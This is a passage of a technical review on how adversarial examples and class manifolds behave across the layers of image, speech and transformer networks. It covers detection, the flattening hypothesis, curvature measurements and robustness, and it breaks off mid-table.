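$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = m\,\frac{r^2}{r^2 - h^2} = m\left(1 + \frac{h^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

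where ρ is the distance measured along the surface. For the digit above, with h = 2 and ρ = 6, the dimension rises by only 11%. It doubles when the height equals the distance to the neighbours. A small perturbation should therefore be hard to detect in pixel space and easier to detect in any layer that magnifies it.

Their results fit this. They applied five attacks to convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and compared each attacked image with its original and with a copy that had random noise of the same size. In the CIFAR-10 network, the attacked images became distinguishable only in the fully connected layers near the end. The difference was largest at the output, where the scores of noisy and clean images overlapped. Random noise of the same size moves an image about as far from the pixel-space manifold as an attack does, so the high dimension at the output reflects what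 the layers do to the perturbation rather than the initial departure from the manifold.

A detector that combined the estimates from all layers separated attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean and noisy ones with an AUC of 98.94% for the CW attack and 82.38% for a single gradient step. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.) The detector also withstood an attack designed to keep the estimated dimension low. However, the estimate is hard to optimise by gradient steps because an image's nearest neighbours can switch abruptly as the image changes, so a better attack might succeed.

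It is also unclear how much of the effect at the output comes from the network's uncertainty. A network's outputs for confidently classified images cluster near the corners of the space of class probabilities. The output for an image on the border between two classes lies between the corners, at similar distances from many neighbours, so its estimated dimension is high even without an attack. Ma and colleagues discarded the clean images that the network misclassified, which removed many of the natural borderline cases. But uncertainty can't explain the whole effect, since the detector also reached 99.78% on an attack that pushes images well past the boundary.

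### Distance from the manifold and position along it

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, estimated the manifold in several hidden layers by training an autoencoder with a 64-number code on clean activations at the end of each block of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet. The reconstruction error, the distance between an activation and the autoencoder's copy of it, estimates the activation's distance from the manifold. The norm of the code indicates how typical the activation's position along the manifold is.

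Images attacked with a single gradient step left the manifold in the early layers. Images from stronger attacks, including CW and PGD, stayed inside it for several layers and differed clearly from normal images only near the end of the network. As the perturbation grew, the reconstruction error changed more than the length of the code, so the researchers conclude that the images move mainly perpendicular to the manifold.

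The two quantities have different units, so a fairer comparison is how well each identifies attacks. The table gives the AUC of detectors for the ResNet-34 that had been trained only on clean images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, reconstruction error | CIFAR-10, code length | CIFAR-100, reconstruction error | CIFAR-100, code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 97.42% | 70.91% | 96.53% | 71.94% |
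| Repeated gradient steps (BIM) | 91.19% | 90.34% | 79.77% | 69.45% |
| DeepFool | 83.21% | 46.24% | 70.70% | 61.18% |
| CW | 78.52% | 49.82% | 73.76% | 60.62% |
| PGD | 69.79% | 75.34% | 58.00% | 76.67% |

For most attacks, distance from the manifold was the better signal, as Wójcik and colleagues conclude. But for PGD, position along the manifold was more informative on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 the distance was little better than guessing. (This didn't happen on SVHN or with the DenseNet.)

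The code length also doesn't reflect much of the movement along the manifold. If the codes for cats and dogs are equally long but point in different directions, an attack that moves a cat image's code to where the dog codes are doesn't change its length.

In a hidden layer, an adversarial image of a cat can leave the class manifold of cats and still be close to the data manifold as a whole, if it is near the class manifold of dogs. This may explain an apparent conflict with Pócoš and colleagues, who found that PGD images move fastest towards the wrong class.

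### Landing among images of another class

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, produced this outcome deliberately. They chose a source image, such as a car, and a guide image, such as a dog, and searched for a small change to the car that would make its activations match the dog's. If φ_k(I) is the activation of image I in layer k, the attack solves

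$$\min_I \lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_{\text{guide}}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_{\text{source}} \rVert_\infty < \delta .$$

No class label appears in this problem. With δ = 10/255, the images still looked like the source, but CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, gave 95% of them the guide's label.

The attack removed on average 88% of the distance between source and guide in the last hidden layer, but only about a third in the second convolutional layer with the same budget. In 71% of cases, the attacked image's three nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer were the same as the guide's.

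Sabour and colleagues then tested whether the attacked images were outliers. They fitted a flat Gaussian model to activations around the guide, to approximate the tangent plane, and found that the attacked images matched it well. This was almost guaranteed, since the attacked images were usually much nearer to the guide than its natural neighbours were. Ordinary adversarial examples are a more informative comparison. When the attack aimed only to change the label, as in Szegedy and colleagues' work, the images did not match the model around their nearest neighbour. So an attack can produce either outliers or typical activations in the last hidden layer, depending on its objective, and the network misclassifies both.

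This kind of attack doesn't seem to need a trained network. When CaffeNet had random weights, chosen so that each layer roughly preserves lengths, the attack still removed 88% of the distance in the last hidden layer. With ordinary random weights it removed 74%. Training had not flattened or untangled anything in these networks, so the architecture may largely explain why the attack can move one image's activations close to another's. The attack was less reliable on handwritten digits and small images, where it sometimes needed changes large enough to show traces of the guide.

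Standard attacks, which use no guide image, can also bring images close to another class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances in the last convolutional layer, scaled by the average distance between images, and found that most attacked images were close to their target class.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, examined neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer takes on an especially simple geometry. If training continues long after a network fits all its training images, the activations of each class in this layer shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The class means end up equally far from their common centre and at equal angles to each other, about 96 degrees for ten classes.

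Su and colleagues trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 to this stage on CIFAR-10 and attacked the training images with PGD at 8/255. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, which has about the same L2 length as the largest PGD perturbation, hardly disturbed the pattern. The attack destroyed it, and images of the same true class no longer clustered together. But when they grouped the attacked images by predicted class, the average of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class. They call this cluster leaping. The match wasn't exact, as the attacked images were more scattered than clean ones and the averages differed in length.

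The attack does not guarantee this result. PGD lowers the probability of the correct class, which could also have moved the activations far from every class mean.

The shift to the wrong class happens late in the network. Su and colleagues built a simple classifier from each layer by assigning an image to the class with the nearest mean activation. The early-layer classifiers labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, although the full network got all of them wrong. The early layers therefore still contain information about the correct class, but 40% isn't their robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the full network.

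Adversarial training also produced neural collapse, with clean and attacked training images clustering around the same class means. But networks trained with TRADES were robust without collapsing, so collapse isn't necessary for robustness. Test images don't collapse the way training images do, so the leap between classes may be less distinct for images the network hasn't seen.

### Off the manifold in some layers but not in others

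These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples leave the manifold and stay off it. A perturbed photograph can be off the manifold in pixel space while its activations in the last hidden layer are among those typical of another class. Minimal attacks often leave the activations on the border between two classes, while PGD tends to push them further into the wrong class. Sabour and colleagues' attack places them next to those of a chosen image.

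If the activation is typical of dogs, the output layer correctly labels it "dog", and the error comes from the earlier layers. This counts against the idea that a network fails because its output layer receives unfamiliar activations. The off-manifold account could still hold in pixel space, since the earlier layers may have failed because the input was off the manifold. The choice of space matters in practice, because exact projection onto the manifold in pixel space would usually return an attacked cat image to the original, whereas projection in the last hidden layer could move its activation even closer to those of dogs.

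### Measurements on transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, but image transformers show a similar progression. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) attacked a 12-layer vision transformer using 500 ImageNet images. This type of model splits an image into patches and represents each one as a vector. Like Sabour and colleagues, they made each image's final representation match a target image's. They then measured the cosine similarity between clean and attacked representations, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

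The attack barely changed the vector that the network uses for classification in layers 0 to 2. The vector diverged gradually from that of the original image in layers 3 to 8, then turned sharply towards the target in layers 9 to 11. Some of the early similarity is expected, because this vector starts out identical for every image. But the vectors for individual patches, which differ between images from the start, also stayed similar in the early layers. The attack optimises for the final approach to the target, so only the timing of that approach is a finding. Without a comparison to random noise, it is unclear how much of the gradual divergence is specific to attacks.

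Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared attacks with ordinary noise in two 12-layer speech transformers, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. They added PGD attacks, Gaussian noise, background babble or a second speaker to recordings, at matched limits on loudness. Loud disturbances of every kind raised the local intrinsic dimensionality. When the disturbances were quiet, the values for ordinary noise fell back towards those of clean speech, but the values for attacks stayed high in the early layers. In Ma and colleagues' image networks, by contrast, the difference appeared in the late layers.

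Ma and colleagues looked for an attacked image's neighbours among clean images, whereas Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues looked for neighbours among recordings with the same kind of disturbance. The speech values therefore describe how attacked recordings are arranged relative to each other, not how far they are from clean speech. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also chose the number of neighbours partly to make the difference from clean speech large, which may exaggerate that difference.

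A higher intrinsic dimension isn't unique to attacks either. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) found that shuffling a text's words raises the intrinsic dimension of its representations in language models. The dimension was also higher for text that the models predicted less well, so some of the increase in speech may also reflect input that is hard to predict.

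## Whether trained networks flatten class manifolds

Attacks move an image towards the wrong class mainly in the late layers, where networks also separate the classes of ordinary images most clearly. According to the flattening hypothesis, layers separate classes by straightening curved class manifolds until a flat boundary fits between them. The hypothesis is about clean data, and the relevant measurements don't all agree.

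Brahma, Wu and She (2016), in *Why Deep Learning Works*, aimed to give the hypothesis its first quantitative support. They proposed several measures of how entangled a manifold is and applied them to synthetic data from a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled into a spiral) and to real data that included photographs of faces. They used deep belief networks, in which each layer learns to model the output of the layer below. They found that the data became flatter in higher layers.

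*Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* cites this result as evidence for flattening in deep learning generally. But *Geometry of Deep Generative Models for Disentangled Representations* (2019) attributes the flattening to unsupervised pretraining, which uses no class labels. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a network does when it learns to classify.

### The flattening index

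One of these measures compares distances along the manifold with straight-line distances.

1. Link each data point to its nearest neighbours, and give each link its straight-line length.
2. For every pair of points, find the shortest path through the links. Its length estimates the geodesic distance, which is the distance along the manifold.
3. Compute the correlation between the path lengths and the straight-line distances over all pairs.
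4. Subtract the correlation from 1.

In symbols,

$$F = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(d_{\text{path}},\, d_{\text{straight}}\big).$$

On a straight line the two distances are equal, so the index F is zero. Five equally spaced points on a half circle of radius 1, each linked to the next, are a curved example.

| Steps apart | Number of pairs | Path length | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
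| 2 | 3 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.30 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.06 | 2.00 |

The path between the two ends is 53% longer than the straight line, but the correlation over the ten pairs is 0.972, so the index is only about 0.03. The correlation is high because both distances grow together as points get farther apart. With many more points on the same half circle, the index falls to about 0.01.

The index also ignores scale. A half circle of radius 100 has a hundredth of the curvature but exactly the same index.

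Folds raise the index much more than bends do. A hairpin curve whose two arms almost touch has an index of about 0.75. This value requires points dense enough for the links to follow the curve. If the arms are closer together than neighbouring points on one arm, links connect one arm to the other, and the index can fall close to zero even though the curve is still folded.

Sparse sampling can also make flat data look curved. Suppose nine points lie in a flat 3-by-3 grid, each linked to the points directly beside, above and below it. Between points that share neither a row nor a column, the path along the links is longer than the straight line. The index is therefore about 0.05, which is higher than for the five points on a half circle.

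These problems matter for the clearest result on a trained classifier. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) adapted the index to a traffic-sign classifier with six convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Layer | Stop signs | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.222 | 0.328 |
| Intermediate | 0.155 | 0.250 |
| Last | 0.041 | 0.083 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that each class is almost linear by the last layer. However, 0.041 is no lower than the index of the half circle, so a class could still be strongly bent. The index could also have fallen from 0.222 without any flattening. In many dimensions a sample is always sparse, and its paths zigzag even if the data are flat. If the data vary in fewer directions in later layers, the paths should become straighter and the index should fall. Measuring an untrained copy of the network would have helped show how much of the fall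 comes from training.

### A circle passing through random layers

Poole and colleagues calculated how a circle of inputs changes as it passes through wide layers with random weights and a smooth non-linearity (tanh). Their simulations with 1,000 units per layer closely matched the calculations.

They tracked two quantities at each layer l. The first, g, is the squared speed at which the activations move as the input travels round the circle. The second, κ, is the curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best at a point. With both adjusted for the width of the layer,

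$$g_l = \chi_1\, g_{l-1}, \qquad \kappa_l^2 = \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1^2} + \frac{\kappa_{l-1}^2}{\chi_1}.$$

Here χ₁ is the factor by which a layer stretches the squared length of a small random perturbation, and χ₂ measures how sharply the non-linearity bends. Stretching a curve reduces its curvature, which is why χ₁ divides the old curvature. The first term in the formula for κ is the curvature that the non-linearity adds.

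Multiplying the two equations gives

$$\kappa_l^2\, g_l = \kappa_{l-1}^2\, g_{l-1} + \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1}\, g_{l-1}.$$

The product κ²g is the squared rate at which the curve changes direction. The last term is never negative, so a random layer of this kind cannot reduce this rate. If χ₁ is greater than 1, the curvature at each point settles at a constant while the curve keeps getting longer, so the total amount of turning grows exponentially. With χ₁ = 2, for example, the curve becomes about 32 times as long over ten layers and, if its curvature stays the same, turns about 32 times as much.

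Poole and colleagues find that the decision boundary becomes flat, rather than the class manifolds. A linear classifier on the last layer has a flat boundary there by definition, even though the same boundary can be extremely curved in pixel space. A network can flatten the boundary in this sense while making the data more curved.

The equations require the second derivative of the non-linearity, which ReLU lacks at zero. For trained image classifiers used in practice, the evidence has to come from measurement.

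### Curvature in trained image networks

In *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, Ilya Kaufman and Omri Azencot measured curvature layer by layer in three VGG networks and three ResNets, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

Curvature is hard to measure because it depends on how a surface bends over short distances, and the nearest images in a dataset are usually far apart. Kaufman and Azencot therefore created close neighbours for each image.

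1. Write each colour channel of the image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest (a singular value decomposition).
2. Remove every possible combination of the ten weakest patterns, which gives 1,024 slightly different images.
3. Pass them all through the network, so that they form a small patch of surface in each layer.
4. Fit a quadratic surface to each patch and read off its principal curvatures, which say how strongly it bends in each direction.
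5. Average their absolute values.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average curvature was 0.00016 at the input, around 0.1 in most hidden layers, and 3.0 at the output. All the other trained networks had the same profile, with a steep rise, a long plateau and another steep rise at the end.

Untrained networks behaved differently. In the untrained VGG networks, curvature matched that of the trained ones for the first half of the layers, then dropped to nearly zero. In the untrained ResNets, it stayed constant until it dropped sharply at the last layer. Training therefore seems to add curvature to the data in the late layers of these networks, whereas under the flattening hypothesis it should remove curvature.

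The first steep rise is less informative than the last. Every image in a patch is the original minus some of the same ten patterns, so the method itself makes the patch flat in pixel space and its curvature near zero at the input, whatever the shape of the manifold of natural photographs. The weakest patterns also contain mostly faint detail, so the patch may extend largely in directions normal to the data manifold. The experiment thus measures how strongly a network bends the space immediately around an image, which may differ from how strongly the class manifold itself curves.

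Comparing layers is also difficult because curvature depends on scale. If a layer halves all distances, the curvature doubles. Scale is unlikely to explain the difference between trained and untrained networks at the output, though, because training normally spreads the class scores farther apart, which would lower the curvature if nothing else changed.

More accurate networks tended to have a larger final rise in curvature. Kaufman and Azencot measured this rise by dividing the difference in curvature between the last two layers by the average curvature over all layers. The ratio was 14 for a ResNet-50 with the usual regularisation and 8 for one with none. In a ResNet-18, the ratio increased during training along with test accuracy. These correlations don't show that curvature improves accuracy, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a good classifier has to flatten the data by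 its last layer.

Some training methods do flatten the hidden layers. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, reduced curvature about tenfold in most layers of the ResNet-50. The curvature still rose steeply at the output.

Kaufman and Azencot suggest that their result may differ from Brahma and colleagues' because of the architectures and datasets. They also consider distances through a neighbour graph less reliable when data are sparse and high-dimensional. The two measures also differ in scale, since the index responds mostly to large folds and principal curvatures respond mostly to bends within a tiny patch. A network could undo a large fold while making the surface more crinkled, which would lower the index and raise the curvature.

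### Capacity, radius and dimension

Cohen and colleagues measured how separable the classes are but did not test whether the manifolds are flat. Suppose a layer has N units and P class manifolds, and each manifold is randomly given one of two labels. The classification capacity α is the largest ratio P/N at which a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups. A layer with higher capacity can separate more classes with the same number of units.

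If every class shrinks to a single point, α reaches its maximum of 2. If a class is just M unrelated points, α is 2/M. For flat manifolds that extend without limit in D directions,

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{D + \tfrac{1}{2}} .$$

With 4,096 units, a flat boundary can separate about 51 such manifolds if D is 80 and about 200 if D is 20. The manifolds are perfectly flat in both cases, so capacity can change fourfold with no change in curvature.

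Cohen and colleagues calculated an effective radius and dimension for real classes. The best flat boundary depends on at most one point from each manifold (or from its convex hull), which they call its anchor point. The anchor point moves as the labels and the other manifolds change. The radius is the size of its spread relative to the distance between class centres, and the dimension is the number of directions in which it spreads. Neither depends on the overall scale of the layer, which avoids the difficulty with curvature.

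They applied this to AlexNet, using sets of 50 ImageNet classes and the 10% of images with the highest scores in each class. Between the pixels and the last hidden layer, the average dimension fell from above 80 to about 20, and the average radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity started at the level expected for random points and ended around ten times higher. Capacity also rose in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, mostly in the late layers.

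Two controls support the conclusion that training causes these changes. In an untrained AlexNet, capacity and geometry barely improved. In the trained network, manifolds made by shuffling images among the classes kept the same properties from layer to layer.

To find out which change mattered most, they replaced each manifold with a ball of the same radius and dimension, which predicted nearly the same capacity. They then gave the balls the measured dimension but kept the radius at its pixel-level value. This produced 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. Changing only the radius helped much less. Lower dimension is therefore the main reason classes become easier to separate, although the class centres also become less correlated.

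Manifold dimension rises in some intermediate layers before it falls. A ReLU on its own usually lowers the radius but raises the dimension, while max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, lowers both. Only blocks of several operations with trained weights consistently improve the geometry.

### Separable classes that stay curved

The striped sheet of paper had to bend before a flat boundary could separate its colours, but classes can also become separable without any change in curvature. Let one class be a circle of radius 1 and the other a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. No straight line separates them. Suppose a layer adds a third coordinate equal to a point's squared distance from the centre. The small circle rises to height 1 and the large one to height 4, so a horizontal plane at height 2.5 separates them. Each circle keeps its original radius, and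 its curvature and flattening index do not change.

Compression can increase curvature. If a layer pulls every point of a class ten times closer to the class centre, the class becomes easier to separate from others, but its curvature rises tenfold and its index stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues report one result that may point towards flattening. They shifted photographs horizontally and vertically, so that the shifted copies of each photograph formed a smooth manifold with two intrinsic dimensions. Such a manifold can extend in more than two directions only if it curves. The manifold's effective dimension dropped sharply after the first convolutional layer. But the layer may simply have shrunk the manifold more in some directions than others, which would also lower its effective dimension.

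The number of directions in which a manifold extends thus differs from its intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data vary locally. As Kaufman and Azencot recount, Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that intrinsic dimension in trained image networks rises in the first layers and then falls steadily, a "hunchback" profile. By the end of the network, it was far lower than the number of principal directions needed to describe the data. Ansuini and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the manifold was highly curved there.

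A gap like this can also arise without curvature if the measurement includes several classes. Ten tight clusters at equal distances from each other need nine principal directions, even if each one is almost a point. Neural collapse produces this arrangement, and flatness and curvature have no useful meaning for a class that has shrunk to a point.

Kaufman and Azencot tested the link directly in a ResNet-18 and found that the gap didn't track curvature across layers. Part of the mismatch was at the input, where the gap was large but the measured curvature was tiny. Their patches are flat at the input by construction, so the test is less informative about that layer than about the others.

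### How well each change is supported

Untangling has the best support. Cohen and colleagues found it in three image networks of different designs, and their controls show that it depends on both training and the true grouping of the images.

Compression is also well supported, though it doesn't increase steadily during training. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer networks to tell even digits from odd ones, using 8,192 MNIST images. In all 1,000 runs, the classes in the hidden layer were more compact and farther apart after training than before. Compression therefore doesn't require a convolutional network or a complex dataset.

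But the classes were most compact after 30 to 40 epochs. They then slowly expanded and moved closer together, without returning to their starting point. About 800 digits that the network still misclassified at the turning point seem to cause this reversal. When Ciceri and colleagues removed these digits and retrained the network, the classes no longer expanded. Removing the same number of random digits had almost no effect. The reversal also occurred in an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Measurements of compression therefore depend on when in training researchers take them.

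On flattening, the most careful recent measurements suggest the opposite. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, avoided sparse sampling by generating images on a dense grid. One dataset shows a square, an ellipse or a heart at every combination of size, rotation and position. The other contains photographs of 20 objects at different angles and sizes. Because neighbouring images are so close together, the differences between them give nearly exact estimates of curvature.

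They also measured reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, and a hairpin whose arms are 0.1 apart has a reach of at most 0.05. Reach falls when a manifold bends sharply or folds back close to itself, so it reflects both of the changes that the index and principal curvatures capture separately.

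Koulakis and Seibold followed both datasets through a β-VAE, an autoencoder that learns a short code for each image. In deeper layers, curvature rose and reach fell, even after they adjusted for scale. The average distance between class manifolds also increased towards the code, so the network untangled the classes without flattening their manifolds.

This result doesn't settle the question for image classifiers, because a β-VAE isn't a classifier. But it conflicts with Brahma and colleagues' findings, since their networks also learned to model images. An earlier study that Kaufman and Azencot cite found that similar autoencoders learned almost flat manifolds. Koulakis and Seibold note that such results depend strongly on the dataset, the architecture and the estimator. Their own curvature estimates are sensitive to the pixel grid, and their method works only up to four or five intrinsic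 dimensions. They haven't applied it to a classifier, but training one on the same shapes and comparing it with an untrained copy would be the most direct test of the flattening hypothesis so far.

Other recent work suggests that the answer varies with the network and its training. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that curvature is small and stays about the same across the layers of language models such as GPT-2 XL, although intrinsic dimension changes with depth. The curvature measure, the share of local variance outside the main directions, is roughly 0.00001. Any smooth surface looks nearly flat from close enough, so the small value alone is weak evidence of flatness, but progressive flattening would make curvature fall with depth instead of staying stable.

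In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), small networks learned a simple two-class task with noise added along the input manifold. As with mixup, the training method affected how curved the representation became. More noise in training lowered the curvature near the class centres, and enough noise made it negative, so the surface there was saddle-shaped rather than flat.

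Flattening is therefore unproven in trained image classifiers, and it is probably wrong as a general account of how they separate classes. The index fell in one traffic-sign network, but lower dimension could explain that. Local curvature rose at the output of every VGG and ResNet tested, but it was measured on tiny patches, so these networks could still unfold the manifold on a larger scale.

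## Whether flattening makes networks fragile

Trained classifiers don't seem to flatten class manifolds as a rule, but some networks have flatter representations than others, and researchers can train a network to have flatter ones. So it still makes sense to ask whether networks with flatter representations are easier to fool.

### Stretching and margins

The argument that flattening does harm is clearest for a fold. Suppose two classes lie on the two arms of a hairpin, 0.1 apart, and a layer unrolls the hairpin so that the arms end up 1 apart. The layer maps the straight line across the gap to a path at least 1 long, so it stretches the line at least tenfold on average. The line leaves the arm at a right angle, so this stretching is normal to the manifold. An attack that steps off the manifold may then move the activation ten times as far as it moved the input. Such factors multiply over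 layers, so a doubling in each of ten layers gives a 1,024-fold stretch.

The same picture also supports the opposite conclusion, that flattening should make the network harder to fool, because better separation leaves a larger margin. After the unrolling, a flat boundary halfway between the arms is 0.5 from each of them instead of 0.05.

Each argument looks at one half of a fraction. If an image's activation is a distance m from the decision boundary in a hidden layer, and the layers before it magnify no displacement by more than a factor K, then a successful attack has a length of at least

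$$\frac{m}{K} .$$

Unrolling the hairpin evenly multiplies both m and K by ten, so in pixel space the boundary stays 0.05 from each arm. It was already that close because the arms were close to each other. Flattening does harm only if it stretches the gap between the arms unevenly. If nearly all the stretching happens in the first hundredth of the gap, right beside one arm, the boundary ends up within 0.001 of that arm.

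Two CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart, while adversarial perturbations average about 0.3, so a network can separate a typical pair without its output changing steeply within 0.3 of either. Some pairs are closer, and the manifold may have tighter folds than a sample of images shows, but the stretching needed to flatten it still seems too small to explain why ordinary networks are fragile.

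### A flat arc with any sensitivity

A small example shows that flatness alone doesn't determine how easy a classifier is to fool. Let the data lie on an arc of the unit circle, with positive angles in one class and negative angles in the other. A layer maps a point with angle θ (in radians) and radius r to

$$(\theta,\; k(r-1)),$$

and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of the sum of the two outputs. Every data point has r = 1, so its second output is zero. The arc becomes a perfectly straight line, and every prediction on it is correct, whatever k is.

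At angle 0.5, the sum is 0.5 + k(r − 1). Moving the point inward by 0.5/k brings the sum to zero, so any larger inward step changes the predicted class. This distance is 0.5 when k = 1 and 0.01 when k = 50. An attack that stays on the arc has to move the point 0.5 in both cases.

A different layer can leave the arc curved. It keeps each point's angle and moves the point from radius r to radius 1 + k(r − 1), so the data stay on the unit circle for every k. The line where the two coordinates add up to 1 separates the classes, as long as no angle exceeds 90 degrees in either direction. The table gives the radial change that brings a point to this line.

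| Layer | Angle of the point | k = 1 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattens the arc | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Flattens the arc | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Leaves the arc curved | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| Leaves the arc curved | −0.5 | 1.51 | 0.030 |

Curvature brings one class closer to the straight boundary by a factor of about two and takes the other farther away by a factor of about three. But raising k from 1 to 50 makes the network fifty times easier to fool at every point, with or without flattening.

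Fragility does not require flattening either, since Tanay and Griffin's tilted linear classifiers were fragile without any hidden layers. In the arc example, k has the same effect as the slope of a tilted boundary.

### Overlap along the manifold

In Haldar and colleagues' account of slow training, linear classifiers also become fragile. The cause in this account is how the classes are arranged along the manifold, not the manifold's curvature.

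In their model, each class fills a box. The boxes overlap in the d high-variance directions, which stand for the manifold, and are separate in the low-variance ones. If they overlap along a share s of each side, the overlap contains a share

$$\nu = s^d$$

of each class. With s = 0.9 and d = 10, that is 35%. Training quickly reduces the loss to a level that depends on ν, using the high-variance directions alone. Any further reduction requires the low-variance directions, which gradient descent learns slowly. With a small overlap, the loss is already low when this slow phase begins, so training appears to have finished while the boundary is still close to the data.

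By this reasoning, untangling the classes should make a network less fragile. If a layer separates them along the directions in which its activations vary most, later layers have less need to learn from small differences in the activations.

The experimental results look impressive. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on clean images for 1,000 epochs with KFAC, a second-order optimiser. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3, the networks correctly classified about 80% of MNIST digits and 40% of Fashion-MNIST images. Haldar and colleagues quote 3.5% for an ordinary MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of a standard first-order method gave about 60% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, higher than the 47.04% they quote for adversarial training.

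When clean training appears to give more robustness than adversarial training, the attack may have failed for a reason other than robustness. The training loss was near zero after about ten epochs, and training for hundreds more tends to enlarge the class scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its predictions or which perturbations fool it. But the loss can become so flat that its computed gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which an attacker can't get a useful gradient even though the decision boundary hasn't moved. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack, or attacking the difference between two scores directly, would show whether this happened here. Without such a check, the robustness figures only weakly support the theory.

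### Smoother layers

Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, found that smoother representations were broadly harder to attack, whereas they should be easier to attack if flattening caused fragility. The researchers trained eight-layer networks on MNIST with 200 units per layer. Each layer learned only from the errors of its own classifier, which had fixed random weights, so the researchers could measure accuracy at every depth.

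Their measure of smoothness comes from principal components. If the variance along the n-th principal direction of the activations falls off like

$$n^{-\alpha},$$

a larger α means that a few directions hold most of the variation. Jiang and colleagues estimated α from the first ten directions, which held more than 95% of the variance. It rose with depth, from below 1 in the first layer.

They then added either Gaussian noise or a perturbation from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-size step in the direction of the gradient's signs. Deeper layers kept more of their accuracy under both. As the Gaussian noise grew, accuracy and α fell together, and their relationship was nearly linear in the first three layers. Under FGSM the relationship was not monotonic, and the researchers say they provide no precise mechanism.

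Much of this has simpler explanations. Perturbations of the same size were added to each layer's own input, not to the pixels. A step of 0.5 does less to activations of size 10 than to pixels between 0 and 1, so deeper layers may look robust only because their activations are larger. Gaussian noise also spreads variance evenly over all directions, which lowers α in any network, so α and accuracy would fall together even if neither affected the other.

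α also doesn't measure curvature. A class spread evenly over a flat ten-dimensional sheet has α = 0 across those ten directions and no curvature. The theorem that links α to smoothness concerns how the variances fall off far down the list, which can't be determined from the first ten.

### How far an attack spreads through the layers

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) measured something closer to K in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they made 50 perturbed copies by running FGSM from random starting points within 8/255 of the original. They followed each cloud of images through several versions of ResNet-50 and measured its width (the radius times the square root of the dimension), using the definitions that Cohen and colleagues developed for classes.

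The cloud widened from layer to layer in an ordinary network but kept roughly the same width in an adversarially trained one. When Dapello and colleagues attacked whole classes with PGD perturbations of up to 1/255, the classes likewise widened fastest in the ordinary network and slowest in the adversarially trained one.

This fits the arc example, in which sensitivity to small displacements matters most. Adversarial training also encourages something close to this, since keeping the copies together helps the network give the same answer for all of them. Dapello and colleagues didn't measure curvature, so their results don't show whether the robust network's classes were flatter.

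They also studied VOneResNet50, whose first stage imitates the primate visual cortex and adds random noise to its output. It is more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50, although the cloud of perturbed copies widens in it too. Their explanation is that the noise already scatters the activations of a single clean image, and a small attack stays within that scatter. At low attack strengths, perturbed images were about as separable as clean ones. Stretching alone therefore doesn't make a network fragile, because later layers may have learned to tolerate displacements of that size.

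In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) report an apparent conflict between sensitivity and robust accuracy. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, 45 of them using one of three single-step attacks. When each network was tested on the attack used in its training, those trained on the attack they call L∞ lost the least accuracy. But these networks' hidden activations moved the farthest on average across all three attacks.

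The conflict arises mostly because the attacks differ in strength. The L∞ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so most pixels change by less than the budget allows, while FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount. At the same nominal budget, undefended networks lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy under the L∞ attack and 23.2 under FGSM. When all the networks were tested with FGSM at the largest budget, the two rankings agreed.

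| Training | Loss of accuracy under FGSM | Movement of activations |
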